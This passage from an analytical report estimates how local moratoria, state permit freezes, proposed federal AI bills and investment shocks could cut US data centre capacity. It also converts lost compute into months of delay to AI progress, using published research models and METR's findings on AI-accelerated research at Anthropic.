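| Zoning approval | City, county or township, and sometimes its voters | Usually six months to a year for a pause; a ban has no end date |
| Water and environmental permits | State agencies | One year in New York; until July 2027 in Oregon; no fixed end in Texas |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator or state regulator | About two years at the utility AEP Ohio; since August 2026 in Texas |
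| Affordable electricity rates | State utility commission or legislature | No fixed end, but a developer who pays more can still build |
| Tax breaks | State legislature, city or county | Until officials restore them; a developer can build without them |
| Permission under state law | Legislature and governor | As long as the law provides, often one year |
| Permission under federal law | Congress and the president | Until the law expires or Congress changes it |

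Local pauses, known as moratoria, are the most common kind of refusal. In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) found a median length of 365 days across 154 moratoria on data centres and energy projects that stated a length. Some end early, as when Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day pause in under five weeks after writing new zoning rules. Others have no end date, such as the ban that 88 percent of voters approved in Monterey Park, California.

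State law limits what local officials can do. Virginia and Pennsylvania don't allow local moratoria. Loudoun County in Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, instead moved to end developers' automatic right to build, so that each project would need a special exception. Pennsylvania now makes local consent a condition of state permits, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Townships there can therefore still refuse individual projects.

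Developers can also sue. After Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, a developer demanded $100 million in damages, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning powers. The commissioners withdrew the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale.

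Utility regulators raise the price of power more often than they refuse it. Michigan's commission approved terms for very large users, including 15-year contracts, exit fees and high minimum bills. A hyperscaler can usually afford such terms, but they are harder on a neocloud that already pays high interest rates.

A developer who can't get a grid connection can generate power on site. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. But these plants need permits too, so a state that freezes environmental permits as well as grid connections, as Texas did in 2026, can block this route.

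### Counts of blocked projects

RegLayer's count of 47 large projects is one of several. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found more disrupted projects in three months than RegLayer found in more than nine months, probably because RegLayer leaves out smaller projects. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a third-quarter count by the research firm Relae.

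| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RegLayer | January to mid-October | Large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked | At least 47 | Not given |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter | The same | 45 | $68 billion |
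| Relae | Third quarter | Projects cancelled after community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

Cancellations rose from seven to 16 in a year by Relae's count, which excludes delays, so the shrinking numbers don't show that opposition faded. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five.

McGuireWoods also puts the value of all projects blocked or delayed up to August 2026 at $64 billion. That figure can't be right if Data Center Watch counted twice as much in the first quarter alone. It matches an estimate that Data Center Watch published in early 2025, so McGuireWoods is probably repeating an old number.

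The number of communities involved also depends on whether the count includes attempted limits or only adopted moratoria. According to Parekh, the *Financial Times* found that more than 1,000 US communities had tried to introduce moratoria or other limits in 2026. Davis and Olson (2026) report in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* that communities have adopted more than 300 local moratoria. They adopted 173 in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025.

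### Polls and ballots

Most Americans don't want a data centre nearby, according to three polls. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports one in which 59 percent were opposed. The share was more than 60 percent in a University of Pennsylvania poll and 70 percent in a March Gallup survey cited by the website Live in the Future. People object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and they see few jobs in return. Bommarito estimates that a very large site permanently employs 50 to 150 workers. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 a few months later, according to Fortune (2026).

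Voters acted on these views on 3 November, when they favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that favoured them. Voters in places that hold such a ballot are probably more worried than average, so the result overstates national opposition. Someone can also oppose a local data centre while using AI every day. The polls are therefore better evidence that developers will struggle to get permits than that the public wants to halt AI.

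### How much capacity is at risk

A cancelled project matters for AI only if it would otherwise have opened. US utilities hold requests for more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of large new loads, and SemiAnalysis considers the vast majority highly speculative. It forecasts that US data centres will add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028. At that pace, a terawatt would take 16 years to build. Bernstein is less sceptical but still considers only about 35 percent of the pipeline credible.

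Projects that were behind schedule from the start can also be mistaken for projects delayed by opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 projects due to open in 2026, with 16 gigawatts of demand, and expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be delayed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that up to 11 gigawatts of the year's capacity showed no sign of construction. Since a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, most of that capacity would have missed 2026 even without local opposition.

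SemiAnalysis looked at which data center projects still needed an approval that local officials had suspended. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with local restrictions, but only 1.5 gigawatts faced a delay. Most of the other projects had legal protection or wouldn't need the approval until the pause was over. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027.

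Opposition is therefore unlikely to have much effect on how much data center capacity opens in 2027. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 gigawatts that year in the 20 largest state markets, and builders have already started on about three-quarters of it. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies more than 24 gigawatts in advanced construction at just 40 campuses. SemiAnalysis is at the optimistic end of the range. When it was forecasting 43 gigawatts for 2027, one prominent investor expected about 25. But its evidence for 2027 consists largely of buildings already standing. Its forecast for 2028 is much less certain, because most of those projects haven't started construction.

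Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also suggest that chips could become scarcer than data centres. Losing some buildings would then reduce compute only slightly, because there would not have been enough chips to fill them.

### What happened to three projects

In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer proposed a $1 billion data center campus, backed by Meta, on more than 1,000 acres. The township adopted a six-month moratorium in November 2025, and the developer withdrew its rezoning request. The township lost the project for good, and Bommarito doesn't link the withdrawal to a replacement site. But the loss to AI was small. At the prices in Van Nieuwerburgh's example, $1 billion pays for the building and power supply of a data center of about 77 megawatts. Elsewhere in Michigan, a utility won approval to supply a project about 18 times that size.

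The developer ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data centre in Chatham County, North Carolina, after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the land could be used for one. The county then adopted a moratorium, and the company sued to overturn it. The moratorium delays this capacity rather than eliminating it, and the length of the delay depends partly on the court. Losing the whole project would remove about 1 percent of the US capacity additions expected in 2028.

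Local opposition, permit problems and a shortage of power have held up Project Jupiter, Oracle's $165 billion Stargate site in New Mexico. In September, Oracle warned its partners that power might arrive late but kept the planned opening date, according to the Korean outlet iNews24. The capacity is still coming, perhaps late, but the delay also hurt the project's loan. Local opposition can therefore make lenders more cautious about the next project even if it doesn't stop this one.

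Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that a refused facility "simply goes elsewhere". None of these three cases shows that happening. The argument is more convincing for a company's spending than for a particular project. Meta can spend the money planned for Howell at another campus, but a developer that has secured land and power in one county can't move them to the next. Moving also gets harder as more places impose limits, and it is hardest when the state that refuses is the one developers had been choosing to avoid refusals elsewhere.

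### Texas and the midterm elections

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that for years, until September, developers considered Texas the easiest state in which to build data centres. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, at first welcomed them. In June he told regulators to make data centres pay for the energy infrastructure they use. In August he halted new grid connections during an audit of proposed projects, and on 21 September the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits to data centres.

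Democratic governors have acted too. New York's Kathy Hochul declined to sign a broader bill in July and instead ordered a one-year pause on environmental permits for data centres above 50 megawatts. SemiAnalysis estimates that this delayed nearly one gigawatt of capacity. Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits until July 2027. Barkin and colleagues found that nine of 20 candidates for governor in the states they followed wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted stricter conditions. The split was about even between the parties.

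In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took several governorships from Republicans. The states where a governorship changed hands hold 37 percent of planned US data centre capacity, according to Jassem (2026), in *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, describes the promises of three of the winners:

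- Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, promised a moratorium on construction and an end to tax breaks for large developers.
- Amy Acton in Ohio promised a moratorium with an exemption for developers who pay all their utility costs, use union labour and meet environmental standards.
- Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia promised a temporary statewide pause while officials study the effects on bills, communities and the environment.

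Texas matters most because it accounts for close to 30 percent of expected US additions in 2028. The state's grid operator aims to file its audit on 10 December, and Abbott could reopen permitting before he leaves office in January. Hinojosa has said she would keep a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections for communities and for household bills. The legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May 2027. Democrats won the Texas House but not the Senate, so the two parties would have to agree on a law.

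Barkin and colleagues calculate that waiting for such a law would add five to nine months to the freeze, compared with a restart in December. If every Texas project due in 2028 slipped by that much, and openings were spread evenly over the year, 8 to 14 gigawatts would open in 2029 instead, equal to between an eighth and a little over a fifth of the US additions expected in 2028. The actual shift should be smaller, since some projects already have permits and others can use the time to order equipment or prepare the site.

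Hinojosa may also find a full moratorium hard to enforce. No single state office decides whether a project goes ahead, and local officials who want the investment may resist. Ellis County, which leads the state in permit requests, voted for Abbott.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a stake in the outcome. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas campus intended mostly for Anthropic, is planned at 6.4 gigawatts, about a third of what the state is expected to add in 2028. Stargate Frontier, a Texas site in OpenAI's programme, would supply 1.8 gigawatts. Both sites will probably open in stages, so a freeze would delay the later stages most.

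### Bills in Congress

State and local refusals slow AI by limiting compute, while some proposals in Congress would restrict the models themselves. *Transformer*'s article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them, and *Reason* (2026) describes a proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A fifth proposal would halt data centre construction nationwide. None of the five proposals had become law by 4 December.

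| Proposal | Status | How it could slow AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposed, in a revised version | A new regulator could block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
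| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | Introduced in September 2026 | Would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed warning signs, and pause advanced development |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez) | Introduced in both chambers | Would stop new construction until Congress passes AI safeguards |

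Of the three bills that *Transformer* compares, the SAFE AI Act could slow progress most directly, because any limit it put on the growth of capabilities would apply to research itself. Under the MONITOR Act, a lab waiting for approval could still use its new model for research, though the model would earn nothing from customers in the meantime. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would have little effect before 2029.

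The Sanders–Casar ban would go furthest but is far from becoming law. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The construction moratorium could last longer than its sponsors intend, because it would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date. The debate guide *Resolved* compares it with California's ban on new nuclear plants, which lasts until there is a federal solution for nuclear waste. There has been none for decades.

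President Trump can veto any of these bills. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month he had told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the US far behind China. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats but remain well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. The current bills also lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Strong federal restrictions on AI before Trump's term ends in January 2029 would therefore probably need his support, which he might give after a serious AI accident or a wave of unrest over job losses.

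### When insecurity speeds AI up

Fear of other countries can make a government more willing to help AI companies. Chatham House argues that security concerns may keep AI spending high for longer than investors alone would, because governments feel pressure to support the industry and armed forces buy more from it. Defence spending is at its highest since the early Cold War, and military contracts helped create Silicon Valley. Chatham House calls its conclusions speculative and doesn't estimate how much compute such support would add.

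*Resolved* cites US Executive Order 14318, which speeds up permits for data centres on federal land. Trump's condition for accepting guardrails is that the US must not fall far behind China, which suggests that rivalry with China makes federal limits weaker.

Yet Texas froze its permits in 2026 even though the US was competing with China and fighting Iran. The federal government has no general power over land use, so a president who wants data centres built faster can offer federal land, money and contracts but can't make a county rezone a field. States can overrule their towns, as West Virginia did in 2025 when it banned them from adopting moratoria on data centres, but that law isn't evidence that insecurity leads governments to remove local obstacles.

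The war may even have strengthened the opposition. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the Democratic victories partly to the war in Iran, the cost of living and anger about data centres. Voters unhappy about the war therefore helped elect governors who had promised to pause construction. Foreign conflict is more likely to speed up AI when voters see AI as part of their defence than when they mainly notice higher bills.

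Higher government spending may not advance the most capable models. Chatham House expects countries to pay for domestic AI suppliers to depend less on the US and China, even if those suppliers cost more or have less mature technology. This spending would add data centres and developers around the world, but much of it would help followers catch up with the leading labs.

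## Convert lost computing power into delay

If a lab ends up with a third of the compute it expected, the simplest estimate of its delay is the time it would have taken to triple its compute. This estimate works as long as AI progress keeps pace with compute, but it is too high if AI systems can do enough of the research to make up for the missing chips. One published model excludes that possibility and another includes it, and they give very different delays for some crashes.

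### Progress in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by the time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Their data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks and, for most of them, pays skilled people to do the same task and times them. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

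The model has two equations. The first links the time horizon to training:

*Y = F(A × C)*

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A stands for the quality of the algorithms, so doubling A is worth as much as doubling the compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation covers how fast algorithms improve:

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps. The term with β makes ideas harder to find as algorithms improve, so each further 10 percent improvement takes more experiments. Neither equation includes researchers, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that research is held back by a shortage of compute, not of people.

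The main result takes three steps.

1. The growth rate of the time horizon equals the growth rates of training compute and algorithms added together, times a constant. The constant is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454.
2. Growth in algorithms settles at λ/β times the growth in experimental compute. If algorithms improved faster than that, new ideas would become harder to find more quickly than experiments multiplied, and progress would slow down again. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95.
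3. If a lab splits its research compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total. Growth in the time horizon is then 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, times the growth in research compute.

On these numbers, ten times as much research compute would eventually make the time horizon nearly eight times as long. If research compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, and if research compute stops growing, the time horizon soon stops growing too. Here, growing half as fast means that compute takes two years instead of one to increase fivefold, which is about 2.2-fold a year.

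### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic scales when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used much the same methods to train every size of model in its family, so the sizes differ mainly in compute. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

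Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, letting each pairing of model family and benchmark start from its own level. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which changed the ratio of text to model size. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have trained it equally well, which raised R² to 0.949.

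The fit is good across about four orders of magnitude, but it supports only the first equation. Models within a family share their algorithms, so comparing them can't test the assumption that better algorithms depend on experimental compute. Someone who expects AI to automate research would dispute that assumption.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation and give them about two-thirds of the weight. Compute still accounts for most of the progress because OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. The forecasts therefore hardly change, and halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

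### The forecast for 2033, checked against 2026

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, to estimate how long a slowdown in compute growth might delay AI progress. In those projections, compute keeps growing at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. On that path, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins.

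The forecast also depends on whether the returns to compute decline. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that they do, the predicted delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 fits the fast phase of the projection, but the slowdown could come sooner if its revenue falls short of what it told investors. Frontier progress also no longer depends on OpenAI's budget alone, because Anthropic has made large compute commitments too.

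The time horizon has grown faster than the forecast assumed. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period but 130.8 days, just over four months, since 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted that the old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours early in the year.

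If a month of work is 170 hours, the time horizon would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to a month in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven months, or in mid-2027 at the faster rate. In either case, OpenAI's projected slowdown would come too late to delay one-month tasks by much. The four-year delay would affect longer tasks.

These dates are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at the old pace, time horizons take about two years to grow that much. METR has warned since May that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor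 of 2.3 either way. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The faster trend is a bigger problem for the model than the imprecise dates, because the derivation assumes steady growth in both compute and the time horizon. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023. Two separate trends fit the data best, with reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several things changed at once when reasoning models arrived, including how labs trained models and how much compute they used to run them. The acceleration could therefore reflect a change in how labs use compute, rather than compute mattering less.

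### Three losses converted into time

Calculating a delay requires only the size of the loss and the rate at which research compute would otherwise grow, not the exact time horizon or its doubling time.

| Loss of research compute | Calculation | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth halves for two years | 24 months at half speed bring 12 months of progress | 12 months |
| Compute is three times lower and grows fivefold a year | log 3 ÷ log 5 = 0.68 years | about 8 months |
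| Compute is three times lower and grows 1.5-fold a year | log 3 ÷ log 1.5 = 2.7 years | 2.7 years |

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows almost 11-fold in two normal years. In two years at half speed it grows 3.3-fold, which normally takes 12 months, so the lab ends up 12 months behind. A four-month doubling time would give larger multiples but the same delay. The lab then stays a year behind until its compute grows faster than the old trend.

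A forecast in months of delay is also safer than one in hours of time horizon, because equal proportional gains in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

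The second and third rows of the table show that the same loss of compute causes a delay four times as long when compute grows slowly. A crash can therefore delay progress both by removing some compute and, if investors stay cautious afterwards, by slowing its replacement.

The same conversion applies to the chip shortages in the Taiwan scenarios, if labs' research compute falls in line with the world total. If chip sales stay flat for one year instead of growing 2.5-fold, the delay is about six months. The delay is about nine months if sales fall by 62 percent, and a year if they stop completely. Labs that serve fewer customers to protect research would face shorter delays.

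### When the loss appears

Whitfill and colleagues assume that new compute improves models immediately. In practice, new funding pays first for a building and then for its chips, and the lab still has to train a model. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, and installing the chips takes three to six. If training, testing and release take nine months (an illustrative figure), the construction lag is 24 to 33 months. Sites that still need power or permits take longer. Meta's Hyperion campus is due to open more than three years after lenders financed it.

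The newest models in November 2026 ran mostly on data centres whose funding was decided in 2024. Any damage from the 2026 credit squeeze would appear in the models of late 2028 and 2029, so the quality of the November 2026 models is no evidence that the squeeze was harmless.

Different shocks affect this sequence at different points. The next table uses the same durations, with three months for installation, and assumes that each shock begins in January 2027.

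| Shock | Compute falls below plan | New models fall behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A landlord withdraws rented compute at 90 days' notice | April 2027 | From early 2028 |
| Chip factories stop | April 2027 | From early 2028 |
| Buyers stop ordering chips for finished buildings | During 2027, after suppliers deliver earlier orders | During 2028 |
| Lenders stop funding new buildings | April to October 2028 | January to July 2029 |

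Experiments would suffer as soon as compute fell short, so a lab might notice the loss well before its customers did.

The third row shows a weakness in the argument that past investment has already secured several years of growth. Computing equipment is the largest cost of a campus, and the owner installs it last. A hyperscaler that lost confidence in 2027 could finish its buildings and leave them half empty. Committed construction therefore protects compute for a couple of years only if buyers still want the chips and can pay for them.

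The lag postpones the loss of computing power but doesn't reduce it. If lenders fund nothing new for a year, a year's worth of data center openings will be lost later, unless builders catch up. Short interruptions are easier to absorb. For example, a project waiting two years for a grid connection isn't delayed if its loan arrives three months late.

### A model in which AI speeds up research

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long the US and China could keep to an agreement to pause AI. Its numbers describe a scenario and are not measurements, but the same model of research can describe a crash:

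*pace of progress = φ(F) × √(research compute)*

F measures capability, from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. φ is how productive research is at a given level of capability, and Gan sets it to rise tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Because the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, a lab needs four times the compute to double its pace. Total compute doubles every six months, and half of it goes to capabilities research. In this scenario, F rises from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and the second half of that rise takes only about three months.

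Gan doesn't calculate the effect of a crash, but the equation can be used to do so. The last column gives the delay if progress were proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

| Research compute from the start of the period | Time from 0 to 1 | Delay in Gan's model | Delay if progress is proportional to compute growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows fourfold a year, as planned | 18 months | – | – |
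| Three times lower, same growth | 25 months | 7 months | 9.5 months |
| Growth halves | 22.5 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Growth stops | 32 months | 14 months | AI never gets there |

The two models predict similar delays from a one-off loss of chips but very different delays from a lasting slowdown. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a lab needs ever more experiments to keep finding better algorithms, so progress soon stops if the lab's stock of chips is fixed. In Gan's model, progress continues with the same chips and speeds up as AI improves.

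Gan's version probably overestimates how well a lab with few chips would do. It has no separate term for ideas becoming harder to find, and it begins at a point where AI already does the engineering. It also assumes that the gain from better AI requires no chips, although AI researchers need them too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

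The appendix on human researchers suggests a position between the two. If AI agents count as extra researchers, they might make the effective workforce grow tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold. Halving compute growth from fivefold a year would then cut growth in the time horizon by about 30 percent, so two years of slower compute growth would delay progress by about seven months instead of 12. Progress would still be slightly faster than with human researchers alone and full compute growth. But if a crash also reduced the compute available for running agents, the workforce would grow more slowly and the delay would rise back towards 12 months.

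### Which model fits 2026

Whitfill and colleagues' model would be wrong for the present if progress had sped up without faster growth in compute. Something like that seems to have happened at Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

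Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, it added about 0.7 years of progress, measured at the earlier rate, in one year.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Training compute is only part of research compute, so if Anthropic's compute for experiments grew unusually fast, some of the acceleration would fit the proportional model.

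Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in August the company publicly described its research as faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The size of the effect surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

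Earlier in the year the evidence looked weaker. Todd's arithmetic in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that AI's help to researchers was probably not enough to explain Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model that spring. Only one of 18 researchers in an internal survey thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. A larger training run would be a simpler explanation for such a sudden jump. METR's later assessment partly supports this, since it attributes some of the acceleration in late 2025 to causes other than AI.

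Research also speeds up less than researchers do. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But a lab whose staff work 1.8 times as fast still has to wait for its experiments to run. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall research went twice as fast, because research needs compute as well as labour.

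In a chip shortage, choosing experiments well would be the most valuable skill. If AI helped a lab learn twice as much from the same experimental compute, the lab could lose half of that compute and still learn as much as before. But well-chosen experiments would not replace the compute that a large final training run needs.

Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

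OpenAI's data suggest a slower change. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. It added that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of research activity. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

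An extrapolation from benchmarks gives the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability on 1 September. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which would make those estimates about 12 and 9 minutes. Everyday work is full of unclear goals and missing context, so agents that do well on tidy benchmarks may add much less to a lab's research. But people direct and correct the agents they work with, so an agent can speed up a project that it could not reliably finish alone.

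The Anthropic evidence makes it hard to defend a model in which only compute matters, but neither lab has reached the point where Gan's model begins. If a disruption in 2027 halved compute growth for two years, a reasonable range for the delay would be seven to 12 months. The upper end would be more likely if the labs also had to cut back on agents.

### Published estimates of what a crash would do

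Few people have estimated how long a crash would delay AI. Todd once suggested that a 50 percent fall in AI share prices might delay transformative AI by a couple of years. If compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a two-year delay means having 25 times less compute than there would have been without the crash. At 2.5-fold growth it means about six times less, and at 1.5-fold growth 2.25 times less. A delay of a couple of years is therefore plausible only if investment falls very far or grows slowly for a long time afterwards.

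Todd later put more weight on the compute that past investment had "baked in". If he is right, a crash causes a long delay only if investors stay away for longer than the construction lag. The two judgements differ on whether investment falls when share prices do, and on whether new advances would revive it before the shortage began.

Mowshowitz, writing in autumn 2025 about fears of an AI bubble, expected a crisis to have "at most modest effects" on when dangerous superintelligence arrives. He put the chance of a lasting 20 percent fall in the Nasdaq within a few years at about 25 percent, but thought most such falls would give investors little information about AI itself. One reply was that labs need enormous sums for data centres and people to produce training data, and that frightened investors might hold back from funding even projects that made economic sense. Mowshowitz's view holds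 if the companies paying for compute can keep spending when investors are frightened. The objection is stronger for OpenAI, which depends on outside money, than for Google DeepMind.

According to another estimate, from around the end of 2025, the compute used for the largest models would grow 200- to 400-fold by 2031, but a burst bubble might cut the total by up to a factor of three. A threefold cut would still leave growth of roughly 70- to 130-fold. This assumes that at least one company can still afford two to four gigawatts for training by 2030, which would require annual revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was already equivalent to $68 billion a year, though most of that money has other uses.

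Compute that grows 200- to 400-fold in five or six years roughly triples every year, so a threefold loss would cause a delay of about a year if that pace continued. But in the same estimate, growth slows around 2030 to little more than the rate at which chips improve. If compute then grew 1.5-fold a year, replacing the loss would take 2.7 years. So even when people agree on how much compute a crash would remove, most of the difference between a "modest" effect and a serious one can come from how fast compute grows afterward.

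The delay also depends on when a crash happens. If lenders stopped funding new buildings in January 2027, models would begin to fall behind in the first half of 2029. On Todd's extrapolation, Claude might by then have been doing nearly all of Anthropic's research for more than a year, and the missing buildings would slow research that no longer depended on humans. If Naam is right about how little agents can do alone, people would still be running the research in 2029, and the shortage would delay progress by close to the full 12 months for each year of missing growth.

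## Allow for what survives a crash

A crash delays frontier AI only to the extent that lost compute is not replaced. If a neocloud or a lab fails, others can take over its chips, buildings, customers or researchers. Some of these transfers take days and others more than a year, and most work less well when demand for AI itself has fallen.

### Hyperscalers' profits and binding contracts

After an AI crash, hyperscalers would be the largest source of money to replace lost investment, because their advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services would still earn profits. CoreWeave budgeted $31 billion to $35 billion for capital expenditure in 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop*). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could replace all of that by raising their combined planned spending by about 5 percent.

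Hyperscalers would step in only if they wanted the capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that they own some data centres and rent others, so when demand shrinks they may move work out of the rented ones. They are therefore likely to help a neocloud that still has customers but cannot borrow, and unlikely to help one that has lost its customers.

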